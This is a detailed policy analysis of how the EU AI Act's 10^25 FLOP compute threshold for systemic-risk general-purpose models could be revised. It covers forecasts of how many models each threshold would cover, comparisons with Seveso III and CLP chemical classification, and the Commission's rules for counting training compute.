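| | Seveso III, Annexes II to VI | AI Act, compute threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the delegation | five years, renewed automatically | five years, renewed automatically |
| Current period ends | August 2027 | August 2029 |
| Last chance to oppose renewal | four months before the end | three months before the end |
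| Time to object to an act | two months, plus two | three months, plus three |
| National laws must change afterwards | yes | no |

The difference in the last row matters most. The AI Act is a regulation, so amendments apply directly in every member state. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in early December 2026, it could be in force by early March 2027, or by early June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Excluding a substance from Seveso III at the pace of the 2012 revision would take about three years.

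Parliament and the Council can revoke the delegation at any time, as under Seveso III, but this would not restore an old threshold. To reverse a change after the objection period, they would have to pass a law or persuade the Commission to amend the threshold again.

Two other bodies advise the Commission. The AI Board is made up of member state representatives and coordinates how the member states apply the Act. The scientific panel is made up of independent experts. In Kutterer's account of the 2023 deal, the panel helps the AI Office develop methods for evaluating models and advises it on which ones have high-impact capabilities. It can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which the Commission may then designate even if the model is below the compute threshold. Neither body can change the threshold or compel the Commission to change it. But a series of alerts about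 models below 10^25 would be good evidence that the threshold excludes some of the models it was meant to cover.

### Requests for a revision since January 2025

The French government was early in asking the Commission to update the threshold, and the criteria and indicators that go with it, by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported the request from a document dated 20 January. The same document called for a pause in new legislation, which a delegated act would not have broken.

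That month the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known for a model it said it had developed at a fraction of the usual cost. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, then told the legal news service Out-Law that large numbers of models had probably exceeded the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that developers could match the capabilities of the leading models with less compute. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes the statement and points out that the first development is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it.

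The Commission had written in March 2025 that the threshold should single out the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves. The threshold no longer does that if large numbers of models exceed it. The spokesperson therefore came close to conceding that the condition in Article 51(3) is met. The Commission could reply that it can still correct the classification of individual models, but Article 51(3) is about the thresholds themselves.

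The Commission had not changed the threshold by August 2025. It was overseeing a code of practice in which providers set out how they will meet their duties, but it had said that the code should not be used to update the threshold.

By then the Commission was reportedly preparing a revision. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported at the end of July that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't promised an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

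Two accounts of an internal Commission document on priorities for 2026 appear to conflict over the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the document moved the criteria for designating models with systemic risk down the list. The headline of LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), includes a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities. Both accounts can be correct if the demoted item was the list of criteria for designating individual models, which the Commission can update separately. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether the demoted measures would still come in 2026.

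On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models, with the old threshold still in place. It can now demand information from providers and access to their models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A provider whose model is just above 10^25 therefore faces more serious consequences than it did a year earlier, even if the model is far from the most advanced.

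As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a draft delegated act. The European Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The AI Board met on 18 November with a review of technological developments on its agenda, but the account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't mention the threshold. The Commission may have an unpublished draft.

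### What the 2026 amendments changed

The legislature amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the compute threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July, amends the Act to make it simpler to apply. Its amendments follow the order of the articles and go from Article 50 to Article 56, so Article 51, which sets the threshold, is unchanged.

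The new regulation gives the Commission two further powers to adopt delegated acts, one under Article 2(13) and one under Article 30(2). To add them to Article 97, it replaces the three paragraphs that list all such powers. The new lists still include the power in Article 51(3), with its original starting date of 1 August 2024. Parliament and the Council thus restated the Commission's power over the threshold without narrowing it or adding a deadline.

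### Positions on a revision

France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. This continues their position of 2023, when they opposed regulating these models at all. They may still be right about the number, because a threshold meant for the leading companies of 2023 could well cover companies that are no longer close to the leaders, including some European ones.

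*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act and raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025. It argued that the 10^25 threshold covered less capable models than legislators had intended. The paper still defended compute as the best measure available for now. It argued that the amount of training data is a worse guide because quality matters more than volume, and that the money invested is even less closely tied to what a model can do.

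The same paper describes capability tests as the best measure in principle. It argues that providers can't yet rely on them fully, because models soon reach the top scores on existing benchmarks and there are no standard methods. It therefore proposes the tests as an optional alternative to compute. This would suit providers, who could choose whichever measure left their models below the threshold. But it would do little about capable models trained with less compute, because their providers would have no reason to choose the test.

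Some critics object to basing the threshold on compute at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that compute thresholds depart from the principle that laws should be technology-neutral, and that they may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine compute thresholds: efficiency gains, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one).

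Raising the compute threshold would not answer this objection and could make the problem worse, because more of the capable models trained with little compute would then fall below it. To address the objection, the Commission would need to use its other power under Article 51(3), which is to add benchmarks and indicators. It could do this and raise the threshold in one delegated act.

Researchers have mostly supported updating the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, was among the experts who in 2025 supported a revision combined with a "rebuttal mechanism", according to Bertuzzi's July report. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so the experts presumably wanted a mechanism that was clearer or easier to use. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*,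 Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) treat revision as routine maintenance and propose regular review periods and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. Regular reviews would supply the timetable that Article 51(3) lacks, but the Commission has not adopted this outside advice as its position.

Civil society groups have lately concentrated on enforcement. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories call for full use of the Commission's powers but don't ask for a different threshold. The heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, which would be a problem with any threshold, and the signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

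### Why the Commission has not acted

In 2025 the Commission explained the delay by saying that it was still studying the question and was waiting for the Joint Research Centre, which had assembled a pool of outside experts. According to the European Commission (2025), the experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025. The study on compute thresholds came out in October, so the Commission's explanation covers the delay only until the autumn of 2025.

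The two developments that Regnier described are a more lasting difficulty. Raising the threshold would release many models from the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would then have to find and designate the capable ones below the new threshold. Lowering it would catch more of the capable models, but also many ordinary ones. This is a good reason to design the revision carefully, but a weaker reason to keep 10^25, which already misses some capable models and catches some ordinary ones.

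The Commission may also have held back from raising the threshold for political reasons. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. That became harder once the Digital Omnibus was before Parliament and the Council, because a higher threshold would have looked like part of the same package. If that was the reason, it no longer applied once the Omnibus became law in July 2026.

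Limited staff and competing work are a better-supported explanation. In February 2025, LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced. A year later, the first item on the Commission's priority list was the procedure for investigating and fining providers, which it needed before its enforcement powers began. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describes the draft, dated 12 March, which the Commission opened to public comment until 9 April. The Digital Omnibus then required that the AI Office have adequate resources, but also put it in charge of many AI systems built on these models. If the threshold review was on the priority list too, however, the list is also evidence against this explanation.

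There is also a case for leaving the threshold alone for a while. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described it as a test of how the law's adaptability fits with legal predictability. Providers plan large training runs well in advance, so frequent changes would make planning harder. A single change announced well ahead would be much less disruptive, and the Commission could have announced one at any time since 2024.

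The Commission may be under less pressure to change the threshold than the maximum fines suggest. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as its first choice and formal powers as an option when talks are not enough. The Commission may also find it easier to handle providers' challenges to their classification one by one than to defend a new number before Parliament and the Council. This case-by-case approach becomes less attractive as more models pass 10^25, because each challenge needs its own assessment and decision.

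## How many AI models a new compute threshold would cover

The AI Act's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest known training run at the time, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about five times the threshold.

If the largest run grows by a factor g each year, a threshold that kept this relative distance would after t years stand at

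10^25 × g^t

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and rose fivefold a year would reach 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years, 125 times its starting level. With fourfold yearly growth, it would reach 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 64 times its starting level.

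The known record for training compute has risen less than this. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times Gemini Ultra. A threshold at a fifth of that would be 10^26. Most of the increase had happened by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Leading developers usually keep their figures secret, so there may be larger runs.

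### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI's latest list has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP of compute. Another 22 are probably below that level, but Epoch can't rule them out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is almost certainly higher by now.

The researchers looked for candidates among recent releases from developers with enough hardware, the top scorers on benchmarks and the most downloaded open models. They then estimated training compute from what the developers had published about the model, its data or the hardware. When the developers had published too little, the researchers often inferred compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute they knew, the estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size matter here because nine of the estimates lie between 1 and 2 × 10^25.

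Twenty-five of the 33 models have a numerical estimate. The table counts how many of them different thresholds would cover.

| Threshold, FLOP | Models at or above it |
| --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 25 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 2 |

If the threshold rose to 10^26, 23 of these models would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. They include GPT-4, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and two models from Mistral, the French company that Clark guessed was above the threshold. The other two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, would still be covered. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, though, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it could also be below the new threshold. Grok 4 isn't on the list but would also be covered. Eight models have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

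This count only approximates the number of models that the AI Act covers. Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants as one, and some providers may persuade the Commission that their models lack high-impact capabilities. Public lists also omit models that a company uses only internally, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover them.

### Forecasts from 2025

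Kumar and Manning published a forecast to 2028 in April 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. The total computing power used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers use 40% of it to train models that they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute, which fixes its size.
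4. The compute divides among models of different sizes as it did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.
5. A program fills each size class with randomly drawn models until the compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. It does this 1,000 times.

The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

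| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The count above 10^25 accelerates. The median rises by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count inside the 90% interval. They had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this result is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim when they call it considerable.

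Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time. Its median forecast is 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The two forecasts have similar medians for the end of 2026, 24 and 30, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

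*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a far wider range. Its projections for the number of models above 10^25, across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026, run from 25 to 2,007. The highest figure is about 80 times the lowest, so a regulator can't plan its staffing around the range. The lowest figure was out of date before the study appeared, since Epoch AI had already counted 30 such models in April 2025.

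### The forecasts against later evidence

Epoch AI's count of 33, or 55 with all the doubtful cases, fits the forecast of 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. But the list doesn't cover the last months of that year, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

Epoch AI's estimates put three models above 10^26 FLOP, counting Grok 4. That looks low, since it is the lower bound of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and Epoch AI had projected 10. The estimates again leave out later models.

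Better evidence about 2026 came on 4 December, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOP, because McCandlish said only "most".

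Kumar and Manning forecast that 12 to 38 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026. For that to happen, most of these models would therefore have to come from other developers. This is possible, but nobody outside those companies can check whether it is true.

The largest training runs may have grown more slowly than the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long, expensive run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Hardware may also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, training runs can keep growing four- or fivefold a year only if they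 use a larger share of the world's chips or last longer.

### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the lower figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. They also cite the burden on smaller developers and research institutions.

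The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this approach, since it also compares models with the current leading ones. A threshold that covers only those leading models follows the definition more closely than one that still covers GPT-4.

The models trained with the most compute aren't necessarily the most capable. McCandlish's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 alone would leave out some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026, and McCandlish argued that recent progress owed much to better algorithms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers in the United States debate. The recommendation doesn't look self-serving, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most competitors and so expects the threshold to affect it more.

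Erben and colleagues wrote before these figures came out. Their proposal assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, which they acknowledged was hard to measure. If that assumption failed, they said, the threshold would have to come down, and regulators might need to exclude models developed before a certain date so that the lower threshold didn't cover old systems.

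### Reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it

Better algorithms are the main reason to lower the compute threshold. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Over three years, that is a factor of between about 6 and 149, so capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would now take between 6.7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

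So a threshold that tracked the same capabilities would have fallen to one of those figures, while one that kept the same distance from a steadily growing frontier would have risen to around 10^27. The results differ by a factor of at least several hundred, although both start from the same number and date. Erben and colleagues leave open whether the threshold should reveal new capabilities early or cover every model that has reached a particular level.

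Serving the second purpose with compute alone would soon become unmanageable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other rules for capabilities that have become cheap and common.

Social adaptation is a reason to raise the threshold. A capability may become less dangerous once people have defences against it, including defences built with other AI models. This could be true of some kinds of cyberattack, but there is no accepted way to measure this effect, and Erben and colleagues admit that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood. They suggest looking at the evaluations of models already covered. If these evaluations keep showing minimal risk, the threshold is probably too low.

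The regulator's limited staff is another reason. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the number of models above 10^25 reaches Kumar and Manning's median of 77 by the end of the year, the unit will have about one person for every two models. With 15 models, it would have more than two people for each. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of both the resources for enforcing the Act and the pace of enforcement.

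The arithmetic makes this argument look more decisive than it is. The Act makes providers evaluate their own models, and the Commission can choose which results to examine closely, so a small staff could oversee 77 models, although it would have to take more of the providers' work on trust. The Commission's budget can also change, and the size of its staff is a poor basis for deciding how dangerous a model is.

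### Twice-yearly reviews or continuous assessment

The summary of Erben and colleagues' study suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. The main text leans towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body, because developers can time releases around scheduled reviews, which can also miss sudden changes. The two approaches can be combined, with permanent staff who follow developments and a formal review every six months.

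If reviews happen at fixed intervals, the regulator has to set each threshold to allow for the growth in compute it expects before the next review. At four- or fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run would double in six months. Developers also need advance notice of threshold changes, since a training run typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues propose publishing non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds.

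Changing the threshold at every review would be awkward under the AI Act. The objection period for a delegated act can last six months, so the Commission could be adopting the next change as the previous one entered into force. Reviews that usually left the threshold unchanged would avoid this problem.

### Thresholds tied to the largest known run

The threshold could also be set by a formula. Erben and colleagues give the example of one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list would be at or above it. Like Seveso's reference to CLP, such a formula would change the law's coverage without an amendment.

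Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 35 models. A steady count would help a regulator plan its work, but the forecast is steady largely because they assume that compute divides among models in the same proportions every year.

If one company disclosed a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26 and all six models would drop below it, although nothing about them had changed. A company could make such an announcement to free its smaller models from the duties. It could also keep a huge run secret, which would keep the threshold low for smaller competitors. Erben and colleagues warn of this kind of strategic disclosure. They also warn that developers couldn't know when they started training whether their model would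 be covered on release. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this uncertainty by fixing the threshold for three months at a time.

A ranking is harder to manipulate. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute at release. With Grok 4 added to Epoch AI's estimates, the tenth-largest model was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Announcing a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the tenth-largest figure only to 3.8 × 10^25. But a ranking depends on knowing the other models' compute, and Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by a factor of three even when it is confident in them.

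Both versions tie the threshold to the largest training runs, so it would not fall to include equally capable models if developers found ways to build them with less compute. Erben and colleagues consider this the most critical problem with such formulas.

### Models that enter or leave after a revision

If the Commission lowered the threshold, the presumption would apply to newly covered models as soon as the delegated act took effect. The extra duties would follow, starting with notification within two weeks. Unlike Seveso III, the AI Act has no transition rule for revisions that change what the law covers. The Commission could make up for this by setting a later date for the delegated act to apply.

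A higher threshold would remove the presumption of systemic risk from some models, but they wouldn't automatically leave the class of models with systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still belong to that class if it matched the most advanced models. For models that fell below the new threshold, the burden of proof would usually shift from the provider to the Commission. The Act doesn't set out a procedure for providers of these models, so they would presumably ask the Commission to confirm that the extra duties had ended.

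Almost every model on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, so the providers have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 before then, the providers of most of these models might never have to meet the extra duties. The models that must comply now are mainly newer ones, which the list doesn't include.

The Commission could still designate individual models below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results and how widely businesses in the EU use the model, so a very capable model trained with little compute could qualify. Erben and colleagues cite this power as a reason the compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect.

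At 10^26, though, the Commission would have to use designation for much more than rare exceptions. Most of the Claude models from 2026 would fall below the threshold, and similar models from other companies might too. The Commission would need evidence and a separate decision for each model it wanted to keep in the class, which would take some of the staff time the higher threshold was supposed to save.

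## Changing what counts as training compute

The AI Act's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, but whether a model exceeds it depends on which computations the provider must count. Changing that rule can change which models are classified as having systemic risk, much as a new toxicity category can change which sites Seveso III covers.

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, a model's training compute includes computation used for activities meant to improve its capabilities before deployment. The recital gives three examples: pre-training (the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text), fine-tuning (further training on smaller, more specialised data) and generating synthetic data (AI-generated training material). It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, failed experiments or models built from parts of other models, and it gives no method for estimating the total.

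### What the Commission counts

The European Commission filled most of these gaps on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

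The table compares the guidelines with the April draft in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) and with a narrower rule from Erben and colleagues. That rule would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model's current state.

| Computation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
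| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | counts | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | counts | counts, under the general rule | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts | counts | doesn't count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | counts | doesn't count | doesn't count if other models could reuse the data |
| Experiments and discarded test runs | doesn't count | doesn't count if only people learned from them | doesn't count |
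| Training the stronger "teacher" model for distillation | not addressed | doesn't count | doesn't count |

How to count compute for reinforcement learning is less settled than the table suggests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The April draft named one form of reinforcement learning, but the July guidelines don't mention the method. Compute used to update the parameters clearly counts. Compute used to generate the attempts probably does too, since they are private training data that the model generates. Training a separate "reward model" to score the attempts doesn't count, but the Commission hasn't specified whether running one does.

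The attempts a model makes during training can account for most of its training compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself. It spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and only 10^11 FLOP learning from it. Leaving out the search would have made its training compute look about 500 times smaller.

For synthetic data, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate samples that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But if the whole experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of it counts. Similarly, the compute for a discarded training run does not count unless the developer builds the next model on its parameters.

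The counting rule can determine whether a combined model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer merges three separately trained models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each into one larger model that uses different parts for different inputs. The Commission would add up their training compute, giving 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests. They admit that developers could exploit this to hide compute.

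### One model under different rules

Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data for it, and nothing else that might count as training compute.

| Rule | Total, FLOP | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July guidelines, private data | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes |
| July guidelines, public data | 8 × 10^24 | no |
| April draft, private or public data | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes |
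| Erben and colleagues, reusable data | 8 × 10^24 | no |

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may not be able to tell it apart from other public material. This reason makes sense for text a provider collects from the internet, but it is odd for data the provider generated itself. A provider could apparently bring its model below the threshold by publishing that data, though few may want to because competitors could then use the data.

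Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare this data to human-written text, whose production nobody counts as training compute, and they want to treat developers who generate data the same as those who buy it. However, they acknowledge that Recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

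### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission describes two methods. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieve.

The second uses the size of the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

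The AI Office applied both methods to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. Training took about 35,000 chip-hours at 56% of each chip's maximum speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

The second formula leaves out some operations that increase with the length of the training texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues calculated in detail. Both figures are around four times the threshold of 10^25, so the error doesn't affect this model's status. But a model at 9.5 × 10^24 by the second formula would be just over the threshold after a correction of the same size.

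The choice of estimation method usually matters more. Across 23 models, hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a model could be at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP by the other. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and average them. The European Commission instead lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The April draft had allowed approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

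A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is within the 30% margin if the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. The hypothetical model above, at 1.1 × 10^25, falls inside that range. The presumption still depends on the compute actually used, but the margin makes an honest mistake near the threshold hard to challenge.

The Commission gives providers this much leeway partly because they have to make their first estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If that estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they have to keep monitoring the model's total training compute throughout its life.

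### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them for this largely with reinforcement learning after pre-training. Erben and colleagues report that this later training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that fine-tuning on example answers used about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

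The later training seems to improve reasoning much more per operation than pre-training does, although the evidence from DeepSeek is a single case. Fine-tuning can have the same effect in small models. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. The counting rule weights every operation equally, so training that produces a large improvement like this adds little to the total.

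The July guidelines also make total training compute harder to predict. The April draft based the first estimate on pre-training alone, which it described as the vast majority of training compute. The July guidelines call for an estimate of the total, although a developer may not know in advance how much reinforcement learning will follow.

The total can also keep rising after release. The Commission treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so several rounds of extra training could take a model past 10^25. This is in tension with Recital 111, which refers to computation before deployment, though the Commission could answer that each updated version is a new deployment.

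### Compute spent when people use a model

A model can often do better if it uses more compute while answering, for example by reasoning for longer or by writing several answers and choosing the best. This compute does not count as training compute, so two models with the same official total can have very different capabilities in use.

The compute a model uses to answer questions is better left out of the threshold because it varies with each question, so there is no single total to compare with 10^25, especially before release. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers for a different reason, which is that the companies that build on a model decide how to use it. That is only partly true, since developers also build techniques that use this extra compute into their own products. One example they mention, OpenAI's o1, is designed to use extra compute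 for reasoning.

The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. The compute a model uses to write an answer counts toward a new model's total if the answer is written as private training data for the new model, but not if it is written for a customer. The guidelines don't address answers that a developer serves to customers and later uses for training. Counting all that compute could greatly increase the new model's total, but ignoring it would let developers leave out the compute used to generate some of their synthetic data.

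The Commission can partly make up for this when a provider contests its model's classification. It then also considers benchmark results, and it advises providers to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

### Who can change the counting rule

The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that counts training compute differently risks an investigation and a fine.

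The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines without the consent of Parliament or the Council. It has promised to review them when experience, court rulings or changes in technology and the market require it, and it expects the list of exclusions to change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the July text was a draft, to be formally adopted after translation. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now offers the text in all 24 official languages and, in May 2026, listed no revised version.

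The Commission has already used the guidelines to change a different threshold, the amount of compute above which a model counts as general-purpose. The Act gives no figure for this. The April draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, based on four example models with roughly a billion parameters. Three months later, the final text raised the figure tenfold to 10^23, because the Commission decided that some of the examples were unrepresentative research models from non-commercial developers. The threshold is only an indicative criterion, but many small developers will use it to decide whether the Act applies to them. Providers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters towards this threshold, so the same model can have two different official totals, one for each threshold.

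### How this compares with chemical classification

Changing a chemical's official class under CLP is a much more formal process.

| | Chemical classification | AI compute counting rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific advice | published opinion from a permanent committee | expert advice, with no opinion required |
| Form of the decision | Commission delegated act | Commission guidelines |
| Parliament or Council can block it | yes | no |
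| Binding on companies | yes | no |
| Notice before it applies | about a year and a half | none required |
| Example of time taken | almost ten years for nitric acid | under three months from consultation to publication |

The speed is useful because training methods change within a year. But developers can't base their plans on a rule that might change during a training run, and outsiders see less of the reasoning. In the nitric acid case, companies could read the committee's opinion and answer it with a new study. For the counting rule, the Commission held a one-month public consultation, showed a version to the member states and took advice from the Joint Research Centre's experts, but it gave only brief reasons for most of its choices.

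The AI Act has bodies that could take on part of the chemical committee's role. The Commission invites the scientific panel and the advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, to contribute to reviews of the guidelines, but neither body has to approve a change. Uuk reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure only in November 2026.

The comparison with CLP is limited because chemical classes affect Seveso sites only as a by-product, whereas the Commission wrote the counting rule specifically for the AI Act. The Commission can therefore consider the effect on coverage before it changes the rule. But because it also enforces the Act, it sets the measurement that it later holds companies to.

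A toxicity class also rests on a fact that scientists can get wrong and later correct, as they did with nitric acid, whereas no experiment can show whether the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data counts as training compute. Researchers could test which counting rule best predicts a model's capabilities, but they would need detailed compute figures that most developers keep secret.

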